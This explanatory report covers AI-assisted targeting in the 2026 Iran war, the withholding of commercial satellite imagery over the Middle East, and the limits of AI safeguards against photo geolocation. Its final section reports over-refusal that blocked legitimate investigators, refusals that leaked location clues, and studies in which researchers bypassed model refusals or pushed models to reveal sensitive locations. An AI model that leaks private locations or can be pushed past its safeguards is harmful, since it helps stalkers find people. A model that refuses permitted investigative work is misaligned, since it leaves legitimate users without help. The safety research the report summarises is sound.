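The published figures are mainly about speed. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of NGA said that in an exercise one targeting team had cut the time between detecting something and engaging it from hours to minutes. According to Breaking Defense, he added that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, about which targets to hit or dismiss. Even at that pace, a unit would need ten hours to review the flags in the launcher example. Defense One (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying that the delay between an object appearing and Maven detecting it had fallen by 80 per cent. Maven had 20,000 active users by then, four times as many as in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year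 of AI, Whitworth says*. NGA also has a scheme for checking the accuracy and reliability of such models before the military relies on them, but the public can't judge how strict it is without seeing scores.

In February 2024 the US military publicly linked particular strikes to Maven for the first time. The strikes, in Iraq and Syria, were retaliation for a deadly drone attack on a base in Jordan. They reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied the system's earlier use in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the first Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, just as Maven was starting. But the findings are evidence against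 claims that AI had already made targeting safer.

The Iran war was a much larger test. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), puts American strikes at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of them. By July the American commander for the region was reportedly telling Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted, though the war was not over. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that operators had very little time to make sure each target was legitimate.

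### Maven's part in the Minab strike

The strike on the Minab school happened on that first day. Investigators with no access to American records traced it to an American missile within days, but they couldn't determine how the school got onto the list. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran now counts 157 dead, somewhat fewer than in early reports.

Press accounts agree that the mistake started with an old record. American databases had listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard site for years. Torpey, citing a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, writes that a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings at the school, which had by then been walled off from the base. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that didn't connect to the main targeting database, so the people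 who planned the strike never saw the note.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the causes were bad intelligence, outdated imagery, and too much reliance on Maven by some staff at Central Command, which ran the war. Planners entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. The pace of the opening attack also left less time to confirm targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

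Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its point about the data is reasonable, since the government keeps primary responsibility for it, according to two people familiar with Palantir's contracts. But after the strike the company added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some errors. The software could therefore have included such a check earlier, though possibly no one had asked for one. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features to prevent it.

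Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the site unless they compared old satellite photos with new ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account. These reports describe a wrong label that passed quickly through software people trusted to catch it, and none describes a vision model mistaking a school for a barracks. Similar mistakes happened before Maven was in general use. The law professor Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes, one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

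Comparing old and new images might have saved the school, and it was quite feasible. At five minutes per site, one person could have checked 1,000 targets in about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Software could have done a first pass, since noticing change is now the task general models do best. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a simpler idea from the Los Angeles Times's reporting, which is to check each target automatically against public services such as Google Maps and have a person look at anything odd. This would also raise false alarms, but each would take only a few minutes to check.

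The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, more than three weeks after the midterm elections, O'Connor wrote. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon meant to hold it until after the midterms. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made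 the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but a person who approves a target without time to check it adds little protection.

### Delivery within minutes

Satellite companies now compete on how soon a customer gets the picture, and Vantor advertises 15 minutes at best. Speed matters when the target can move. A launcher that drives off at 40 km/h just after the satellite passes could be anywhere within 10 km after 15 minutes, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After 90 minutes, the area is about 11,000 square kilometres.

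Fast delivery of satellite images helps little if reading them takes hours. Gupta and colleagues estimate that SIREN would take about 1.6 minutes to answer eight questions about 100 square kilometres, Claude Opus 5.5 about an hour and a half, and GPT-6.1 Sol about four hours. Users could shorten the last two times by sending many requests at once, at extra cost. For now, specialised software such as SIREN has a clear advantage when minutes matter.

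Some companies want to analyze images in orbit. Planet's newer Pelican satellites carry Nvidia processors that can run detectors, so a satellite can send down a short list of coordinates before the picture. An operator who receives the list first has nothing to check it against, and an army in a hurry may be tempted to act before the picture arrives. At the rates in the launcher example, nearly all the coordinates would be wrong.

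Governments have the strongest reason to pay for faster delivery. NGA has invited companies to submit their vision models for a 90-day accreditation, and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) notes that passing could help firms win contracts. Reporters benefit much less, because a picture delivered the same evening is early enough to test an official account of a strike. Faster delivery would not have helped at Minab either, where the image that showed a playground was eight years old.

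## What the 2026 withholding of Middle East imagery achieved

When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, a newsroom that subscribed to Planet could see recent pictures of any American base in the Gulf. After 4 April, the newest pictures it could see were from 8 March. This restriction is the best available test of whether limits on American companies stop attacks or mostly stop reporting. The test is imperfect because Planet changed its rules three times in a month, the fighting changed over the same period, and foreign companies kept selling images.

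### Four days, two weeks, then indefinitely

On 6 March Planet began holding new images of the Gulf states and nearby war zones for 96 hours. According to TRT World (2026), the hold did not cover Iran, and Planet did not say whether American officials had asked for it. The company soon lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and the allied bases near it. Breaking Defense obtained the notice to customers, dated 9 March, though CJR gives 11 March. Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* reports that Planet told Reuters the step was temporary.

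On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold" of images of the region. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the hold covered images taken since 9 March and that Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended. Until then, Planet would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. The BBC checked Planet's portal and found that the hold seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza (*Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*).

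Vantor limited who could order new pictures or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces were operating or where enemies were attacking. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Vantor promised not to delay the free images of Iran it gives newsrooms, but that it had never given them images of American or allied forces. By April, Vantor was also delaying its free images of the Persian Gulf.

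| Date in 2026 | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 6 March | Planet delays new images of the Gulf states by four days |
| 9 to 11 March | Planet extends the delay to 14 days and adds Iran; Vantor confirms its own limits |
| 4 April | Planet withholds everything taken since 9 March, at the government's request |
| Early July | Planet reopens archived images of the region |
| By early October | The closed zones are much smaller but still exist |
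| November and early December | News reports still describe limits, including over Gaza and southern Lebanon |

The trade publication SatNews reported on 5 July that Planet had quietly lifted its restrictions. Four days later, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation that described American companies as still limiting sharp images of Iran and its neighbours. The Times may have done much of that work before the archive reopened. Apollo Mapping told customers on 6 October, in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that it still could not deliver high-resolution images of some places, though these zones had shrunk significantly in the previous weeks. This is better evidence, because the company sells other operators' images and would hear about refused orders.

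Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on 30 November that Planet's limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) again described the companies as restricting access, but it relied on the New York Times and may have been repeating November's news. Most likely, the limits never fully ended. Planet could also have tightened them again after the United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July, without announcing it, since it had not publicly announced loosening them either.

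### A request backed by contracts

The government did not order companies to withhold the imagery. CJR reports that the government has never formally used shutter control, its legal power to make some licensed companies withhold imagery. A later SatNews article says of 2026, "The White House asked, and the imagery went away." Accounts that call the April hold shutter control, including SatNews's own July report, blur the difference between a request and an order.

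Unlike an order, a request doesn't need a cabinet secretary's decision or have to cover the smallest area for the shortest time. Reporters also have nothing to challenge in court, because a company can stop selling its own pictures whenever it likes. The company can refuse in theory, but the US government is the largest customer of both Planet and Vantor, and Рудич writes that defence and intelligence contracts bring some operators as much as 59 per cent of their revenue.

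It is harder to tell how voluntary the March limits were. Planet insisted the 14-day delay was its own decision, made after consulting experts inside and outside government, but three industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access. The Washington Post wrote that Vantor, too, had complied with government requests, but Vantor said nobody in government had contacted it. Both accounts could be true if officials gave general guidance about sensitive areas and Vantor didn't count that as a request.

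### What Iran could still see

Planet said it wanted to keep its images from helping anyone attack allied troops and civilians. Iran hit an E-3 radar plane at Prince Sultan Air Base on 27 March, when the newest pictures of the base available from Planet's archive should have been two weeks old. Iran controlled a satellite that had photographed the base that month, and Russia was reportedly sharing images as well. Iranian news agencies had also published sharp pictures of damaged American bases from the start of the war, so Iran didn't need Planet's images to see whether its missiles had hit.

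This shows that withholding did not keep Iran from finding targets, but not that it had no effect. Planet photographs most of the Earth's land every day, which Iran's satellites could not do, so Planet's pictures could have filled the gaps between their passes. The hold may also have mattered more against armed groups in Iraq or Yemen that had no satellites, though it is not known to have stopped any attack.

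The number of attacks can't show whether withholding imagery worked either. The indefinite hold began on 4 April, and a ceasefire followed later that month. By the time American attacks resumed in July, Planet had reportedly reopened its archive. The heavy fighting in March therefore tested the 14-day delay, while the indefinite hold was barely tested.

Sam Lair, the researcher who thought a two-week delay solved the targeting problem, told CJR he wasn't sure the indefinite hold did. A two-week delay is enough to protect launchers, ships and portable radars, which will usually have moved by then. It does less to hide habits. An enemy could learn from a month of old pictures that the E-3 had parked repeatedly on the same taxiway. Troops who stay in a new building for six weeks are also exposed, because a picture taken in the third week is released while they are still there. A commander can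 park the aircraft elsewhere but may have nowhere else to house the troops.

The backdating is harder to defend. Under the 14-day rule, customers should already have been able to see pictures taken up to about 21 March by 4 April. The new hold covered pictures from 9 March onward, so it withdrew nearly two weeks of pictures that Planet had already released. Anyone collecting images for Iran would have had time to copy them, but reporters who hadn't done so no longer could.

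General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, told a conference on 1 April that commanders could try to ignore commercial imagery or tell companies what to do, but that having nowhere to hide in wartime was "just the way it is". He wanted war games to include an enemy who buys such images, which they had seldom done.

### Counting the damage from Iran's pictures

With American images unavailable, the Washington Post collected 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media said showed damage to American bases, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer, which carried the analysis. Reporters geolocated each image to check that it showed the place in its caption. They then compared the images with free ones from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and with Planet's sharper ones where these existed, mostly from before 9 March.

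The comparison confirmed 109 of the 128 images and was inconclusive for the other 19, which the reporters set aside. They found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the 128. A Sentinel-2 pixel is 10 m across, so a hangar 60 m long and 40 m wide fills about 24 pixels, and a fire that destroys it changes most of them. A radar dome 10 m across fills about one. The reporters could therefore check a burnt hangar with some confidence, but a damaged antenna only with luck.

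The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites, using images up to 14 April. More than half the damage was at the Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain and three bases in Kuwait. Ten of the structures were not in Iran's pictures, and the reporters found them by searching Planet's. When Iran's picture was the only sharp one, they counted one structure even if several seemed to have burned. They also left out allied bases and oil refineries, so the true total is probably higher. Lair and William Goodhind of Contested Ground, a project that studies satellite images of war, checked the work.

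Iran chose which pictures to publish. This matters less for conclusions about whether a particular building burned down than for conclusions about how precise the attacks were. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, inferred that they were precise because he saw no stray craters in the images, but Iran had little reason to publish pictures of its misses. The US military disputed that the damage was extensive or showed failures, and said it would give a fuller account after the war.

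Withholding the imagery delayed the story but did not keep the damage secret. The Post published its count in May, more than two months after the first strikes, and the total was far larger than anything the government had acknowledged. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that his team would normally have used recent American images. He thought more highly of Iran's targeting afterward.

### What reporters could not do

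Several reporters told CJR they had dropped stories about armaments, where forces were, and damage to American equipment. Logan Williams of Bellingcat missed Planet's daily pictures, which had helped his team notice things nobody had reported and follow ships that carried stolen grain and hid or faked their positions. A reporter who already knows where to look can buy a single picture from another supplier, but that doesn't replace daily coverage for finding unexpected stories.

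Even Planet's first limit, a four-day hold, was too long for quick checks. Benjamin Strick wanted images within 24 to 72 hours of a strike. The hold did not cover Iran, so reporters could still examine the school at Minab in the first week.

Much of the remaining work moved to coarser images. The New York Times used Sentinel images to show how widely Israel was destroying towns in southern Lebanon. Bloomberg found tankers that were probably loading at Iran's Kharg Island, and Reuters found a suspected oil spill nearby that covered dozens of square kilometres. For New Lines Magazine, Chris Osieck and colleagues traced the smoke from Israeli strikes on Tehran's oil depots using weather satellites, wind patterns and geolocated videos, and bought sharper images from Airbus when they needed them. All of these subjects were large; a 300 m tanker, for example, is 30 pixels long in a Sentinel-2 image.

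The craters that the New York Times counted in Gaza in 2023, as evidence of 2,000-pound bombs, were about 12 m across, or roughly one pixel in a coarse Sentinel-2 image. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times opinion video about a tool that has tracked destruction in Gaza since 2023 by combining European images with sharp American ones. Without the sharp ones, it is difficult to tell what kind of building an attack destroyed or which weapon did it. An investigator can still report that a block has gone, but a war crimes inquiry would need to know whether it held a clinic or a warehouse and how large the bomb was. According to the video, aid workers also use such images to judge what displaced people need and whether their camps are safe.

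People with money could get around some of the withholding. Arab News' *Unable to return, displaced southern Lebanese turn to satellite images* (2026) reported in June that families who had fled border villages were pooling money with neighbours to buy pictures of their homes. Xinhua's *Satellite imagery offers an expensive window into war damage in S. Lebanon* (2026) reported in September that one sharp image cost $200 to $500. Fatina Nasrallah paid $300 and saw a pile of stones where her house in Khiam had been, a house that had taken more than six years to save for. Dozens of beekeepers in Shebaa used such pictures to check hives they could no longer reach.

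Neither report names the sellers, but someone was evidently selling sharp images of southern Lebanon while Planet's limits covered that area. If a beekeeper could buy one, an armed group could have bought one through a front company. The limits were harder on people who needed many images. An organisation that wanted a monthly image of each of 50 villages would need 600 a year, which would cost $120,000 to $300,000 at those prices, or less if one image covered several villages.

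### Protecting troops or hiding damage

The government has said little publicly about why it asked. The Pentagon told Reuters that it does not comment on intelligence matters, and the National Security Council and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not answer CJR. Elsewhere, officials and members of Congress have justified the request by saying that Iran could use commercial images to find and hit American forces. By late April, Iranian strikes had killed seven service members on American bases and injured more than 400. Goodhind thought that Iran had deliberately aimed at living quarters to cause mass casualties. Commanders rarely learn which picture an enemy used, so a government that waited for proof could not act until after an attack.

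Critics suspect the government was hiding embarrassing information. Lair guessed that "embarrassing things that open-source information revealed," such as pictures of dead schoolgirls and dead American service members, had driven the indefinite hold. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, told CJR that he would like to believe the aim was to protect troops but thought it was to restrict the public's view. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, the opinion piece behind the video, Ballinger and Toombs (2026) call the hold an attempt at censorship. Ollie Ballinger, who presents the video, studies conflicts from satellite images and lost access to images he uses in his work.

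Planet's first hold covered the Gulf bases but not Iran, which is odd if the aim was to hide what had happened at Minab. Planet added Iran on 9 March, two days after President Trump blamed Iran for the school and a day after a video of an American missile there appeared. That timing looks bad, but no document or official has linked the change to those events, and Planet was still calling the decision its own.

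The places covered are better evidence than the dates. Pictures of an American base can help Iran considerably. Pictures of Iran mostly show things Iranian officers can inspect on foot, so the security case for hiding them is weaker, though they might reveal American troops or show Iran which decoys had worked. Vantor at first kept sending newsrooms pictures of Iran without delay, and its free releases mostly showed damage to Iranian sites. The public therefore saw more of the damage American bombs did to Iranian bases than of the damage Iranian missiles did to American ones. Vantor's policy of protecting allied forces explains this imbalance without any intent to mislead, but the imbalance still made the American side look better.

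The restriction is hardest for officials to justify in Gaza and southern Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani writes that the limits reached places where American forces are not officially stationed. Planet's stated reason did cover allied personnel, and Israeli troops were in both areas. The concern for troops is believable and might justify a delay of days or weeks, but it hardly justifies keeping reporters from months-old pictures of flattened streets. Officials may have drawn a large box on the map because it is easy to administer and has no downside for them.

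Other blank areas lay well outside the war zone. According to Рудич, these included Edwards Air Force Base in California, and parts of Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. Blanking out a place can draw attention to it. BuzzFeed News, for example, used the grey tiles on Baidu's maps to look for camps in Xinjiang.

### Earlier limits over Gaza and Ukraine

Companies had restricted images before, usually with less notice. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Key providers of satellite images have begun to restrict imagery of Gaza* cites a November 2023 Semafor report that several companies were restricting pictures of Gaza after a New York Times story. Planet confirmed in 2023 that it had delayed high-resolution images, and CJR says Maxar, now Vantor, did much the same.

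Governments' openness with satellite images has tended to depend on whom the images help. In 2022 US officials encouraged companies to publish pictures of Russian forces and war damage in Ukraine. Ukraine got companies to limit images of its territory in 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought, as part of a pause in aid and intelligence sharing. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Yale lab that studied El Fasher, called the 2026 limits business as usual and said the only difference was that the public knew about them.

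### Europe delays its free images

Reporters who lost Planet's images relied on the European Union's Sentinel satellites, and the United States asked the EU to delay those images too. Malagis' *EU imposes 24 hour delay on Copernicus Sentinel data* (2026) reports that the request came in an American diplomatic note on 26 May and that an EU security committee supported it on 10 June. On 13 July the Council of the European Union (2026) told the European Commission to wait 24 hours after collection before releasing Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman. In 2023, Sentinel-1 images were available in under three hours on average.

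A day's delay matters a lot for ships, which can be hundreds of kilometres away by the time the image appears, but very little for a destroyed village, since the satellites pass over only every few days anyway. The mapping site Geoawesome makes a similar point and calls the measure a delay rather than a blackout. The measure is close to what Lair recommended, but shorter and over a smaller area.

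Europe then became much less open about the delay. On 29 July the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared only the publication of the decision null and void, and didn't mention the delay itself. In late October Bellingcat revealed that Sentinel images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been appearing more than 24 hours late since March, months before the American note. Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) lists the four zones that Bellingcat found still affected: the eastern Mediterranean with the Israeli coast, the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman.

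On 5 November an EU spokesperson acknowledged "restrictive measures" to protect European interests from possible threats, but would not confirm which places they covered. The spokesperson said such procedures stay secret unless the Council decides otherwise. When a delay is undisclosed, a researcher who finds no picture of Gaza City on Tuesday may wrongly conclude that the satellite took none.

### New rules, new satellites

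The US House intelligence committee wants to replace voluntary limits with compulsory ones. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* reports that the committee approved a 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act with measures to stop satellite operators from sharing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security" with the public. That phrase, from the committee's summary, doesn't specify a resolution, an area, or an age after which an image becomes harmless, so almost any recent image of a war zone might qualify, depending on who decides.

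The New York Times reported that the committee asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. This is probably the same measure, in which case Congress would be leaving the important choices to the officials who write the plan. ICEYE, a radar satellite company, asked to take part in writing it. Payload thinks the measure would end the companies' power to regulate themselves. That could be an improvement if the plan published the restricted areas, set time limits and included a way to appeal, none of which the 2026 request did.

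The Senate committee wrote its own bill, and the two chambers would have to agree on one text. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes no such limit in its sections on the intelligence agencies or on AI, but it does include a review of how the agencies use AI in choosing lethal targets. Neither bill could bind a foreign supplier. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China can easily supply pictures of the same places.

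Gulf governments also had reason to worry about depending on American companies, since the limits covered their own territory. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) examines their response. In August Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which have imaging satellites. The link between the pact and satellites is Kelevitch's interpretation, as the announcement stressed troops, warheads and money. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, with five radar satellites at 25 cm resolution that became fully operational on 9 June. But it had launched all five before the war, so the withholding can't have prompted them.

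Kelevitch argues that the region has exchanged one dependence for others. The Emirati satellites come from a partnership with Finland's Iceye, Chinese rockets launched all of Pakistan's, and European companies built Turkey's sharpest optical satellite. This argument understates what the Emirates gained, because Washington can't switch off a satellite that they already control, even though a supplier can refuse to build the next one.

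Common Space, the non-profit Greer co-founded, wants to launch a satellite for reporters and aid groups without depending on any government's contracts. It is looking for a country outside American control to base the satellite in, but that country would have its own licensing law and its own allies, as the European delays show. Common Space also has to raise the money and find a way to keep the pictures from people who would use them to choose targets, the risk Planet gave as its reason for withholding imagery. Рудич mentions independent groups that plan to launch satellites in 2028. A single satellite would cover far less than Planet's fleet of more than 200, so its operators would have to choose each day which places to photograph.

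## Whether safeguards in models can separate helpful from harmful uses

Van der Weide took a few minutes to find the apartment in Oeiras where someone had filmed a video of the view, and he did it to teach other investigators. A man searching for a former girlfriend could upload a frame from the same video to a chatbot and ask the same question, and the correct answer would be the same. The two requests differ only in what the user intends to do with the answer, which the model can't know unless the user reveals it.

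### Policies and refusals

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation, but don't mention location. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most specific. It forbids tracking a person's physical location without consent, even by analysing data collected earlier. It also forbids finding the people behind anonymous accounts in order to harass or surveil them.

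Anthropic exempts journalism unless it serves a forbidden purpose, and Google may make exceptions for documentary work. Rules like these correctly allow what Van der Weide did and forbid what the stalker did. They can justify closing an account once the company learns what a user is doing, but they don't help the model decide whether to answer a question when it arrives.

Developers therefore also train models to refuse some requests. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which their makers have since replaced. Claude gave coordinates for only 29 per cent of direct requests. But more than 94 per cent of the two models' refusals still described the clues to the location in detail and withheld only the location itself. A patient person could use such a description to search a map. The researchers also bypassed both models'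 refusals completely.

Claude Opus 4.5 would have refused an investigator's request for coordinates about seven times in ten. Refusals can also depend on things that have little to do with harm. In tests by Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 named the right city for 46.9 per cent of pictures when asked directly, but for only 38.1 per cent with a more elaborate two-stage method, largely because that method triggered refusals. Honest users have less reason than stalkers to work around a refusal, and more to lose if they do, since OpenAI forbids circumventing its safeguards.

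Refusing every request to locate a photograph would also block uncontroversial uses. In an April 2025 statement quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI listed finding locations in emergency response among the benefits of its new models. Developers evidently don't want to refuse every request, since the best models from Anthropic and Google gave Postma and Ramalho coordinates for ordinary photographs.

### Vaguer answers

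A model could also name the city and withhold the street. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024), Mendes and colleagues collected 1,000 conversations in which people questioned GPT-4V about where a picture was taken, and marked how much each reply gave away. They then tested whether other models could tell when a reply had revealed too much. Models with suitable instructions could do this when the limit was the country or city, but they seemed to need special training to notice that a reply had named a restaurant or building.

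A fixed limit on location detail can block harmless answers, such as naming Paris as the location of a tourist's photo in front of the Eiffel Tower. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang et al., 2026) tested whether 14 leading models adjust the detail to the situation. Contextual integrity is the principle that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. The models often revealed too much in sensitive situations, and users could push them into revealing more.

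*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal calculations while it answers, so that it gives a location in as much detail as suits the picture. The researchers tested it on four fairly small open models. Whoever runs the model has to apply the adjustment, so a company could use it to restrain its chatbot, but a person running a private copy could leave it out.

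Vague answers from a model would have been of little use to Taylor, who already knew the city and needed the street, or to Sato, who was looking for a particular railway station. But an abusive former partner may need only the name of the city. Judging sensitivity from the picture can also block useful work, because a frightened person's video from a war zone is both highly sensitive and exactly what investigators need to locate.

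### Verified users, logs and bans

A developer could keep strict limits for the public and lift them for vetted newsrooms and human rights groups. None of the three policies describes such a scheme for locating photographs. Anthropic names two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and can also adjust its restrictions by contract for some government customers. OpenAI may exempt particular partners case by case, such as those in national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Governments therefore have a clearer route to an exception than reporters do.

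A scheme to verify reporters would have to define who counts as one. The New York Times would pass, but a freelancer in Sudan or a volunteer who locates disaster photographs might not. Verification would also show who users are but not why they are asking. The American police officers accused of using licence-plate readers to stalk women had authorised access. The developer would hold a record of the pictures a newsroom was trying to locate, perhaps including unpublished ones from a source in danger.

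With logs, a company can consider what a user does over time. One question about one picture is almost no evidence of harmful use, but 20 questions about the same woman's pictures, with her name attached, are much stronger evidence. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off users it suspects of breaking its rules. A support page about Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, including violations of privacy.

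Honest users greatly outnumber stalkers, so even a careful monitor would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose a million people a month ask a model to locate a picture, and 100 of them are stalking someone. A monitor that catches half the stalkers and wrongly flags one honest user in a thousand would produce 50 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. Investigators would be especially likely to be flagged because, like stalkers, they examine one person's pictures for weeks. Human reviewers could sort through 1,050 accounts, but they would have to read many innocent people's messages. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake. A stalker who loses an account can open another, though Anthropic forbids this, or switch to a model that requires no account.

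### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy. The developer can't log what the copy does or ban its user, and the user can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A later version with better safeguards doesn't change the copies people already have.

Wang and colleagues left open models out of their tests because, they wrote, these couldn't yet locate pictures precisely. The best open models now can, since Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's own Opus 5 in the company's test. Light Stalking's *Removing Exif Data Is No Longer Enough* reports that the security company McAfee tested much smaller open models on 21,236 travel photographs. Qwen3 VL 30B identified the city and country for 91 per cent and Gemma3 27B for 87 per cent.

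Travel photographs are easy for models to locate, though. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 73 per cent of photographs that prominently showed a world-famous landmark and 48 per cent of the rest. They point out that an attacker can get around any model's safeguards by switching to an unguarded model. A determined attacker can do this, but people with no training gain most from a model, and many of them will use whatever chatbot is already on their phone. Refusals by the popular chatbots may stop many requests like those that GeoSpy's users made, but nobody has measured how many.

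Investigators have their own reasons to want models they can download. A newsroom that runs its own copy doesn't have to send a source's pictures to an outside company, and no company can withdraw the model halfway through an investigation.

### Altering a photograph before posting it

People can also protect a picture themselves, for example with tools that add faint noise to it. A model converts a picture into lists of numbers before interpreting it, and slight changes to many pixels can shift those numbers a long way. The tool's designer calculates the changes using models whose workings are public, and hopes the same changes will mislead closed models such as Gemini. *GeoShield* (2025) concentrates the noise on the parts of the picture that reveal the location.

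GeoCloak, which Wu and colleagues built, mostly edits the clues to where a photograph was taken. One AI model lists the clues and guesses the location. Another erases a sign, swaps a post box for a type used in a nearby country, or adds a misleading object, and the first model guesses again. The cycle stops when the guess is wrong and the picture still looks much the same, or after 20 rounds. In one case the program failed twice to alter a shop sign acceptably, so it replaced a Moroccan-style sofa, and the first model's guess moved to Algeria.

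*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026), by contrast, lets users choose how precise a location the picture may reveal and approve the edits themselves. Jin, Li and Sun tested it on locations and other private details. Wang and colleagues use an image generator to rebuild the picture with small changes that steer GeoCLIP, which compares pictures with coordinates, towards a false location. They make the changes in the generator's compressed version of the picture, which leaves fewer visible marks than changing pixels directly.

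| Tool | What the test counted | Unprotected pictures | Protected pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GeoShield* | Right city, average of 11 combinations of model and method | 41.2% | 19.7% |
| GeoCloak | The same | 41.2% | 9.9% |
| VeilLens | Within 0.5 km, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% | 14.6% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | Within 1 km, five commercial models | Average error under 20 km | Below 5% for every model |

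Only the first two rows are directly comparable, and GeoCloak's own designers ran the retest that produced them. Wang and colleagues also found that GeoShield protected everyday photographs less well than street views, and was less effective against newer models. Their method increased the average error by up to 11 times, which would turn an error of 20 km into one of about 220 km. They also mention errors of more than 2,500 km, which don't fit those figures and may come from harder pictures.

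Protection does seem to carry over to models that the designers didn't build against. GeoCloak relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it cut the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at naming the city from 51.3 to 13.8 per cent. On one set of pictures, it cut the success rate of GeoSeer, the commercial service, from 30.7 to 5.7 per cent. Telling the model to distrust altered clues raised an attacker's success at finding the city in protected pictures only from 11.1 to 15.9 per cent. Neither team tested the models that did best in Bellingcat's October trial, so the protection may already be weaker than these figures suggest.

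Tools that protect pictures by adding noise can badly spoil them. Two people rated 100 pictures for Wu and colleagues on a five-point scale, without knowing which tool had altered them. GeoCloak's pictures averaged 4.43 and GeoShield's 2.53. The noise-based tools had produced floating text and disembodied heads. In a 25-person study of VeilLens, participants preferred the protected picture to the original in 106 of 150 responses, but only 13 were willing to use the tool in everyday sharing.

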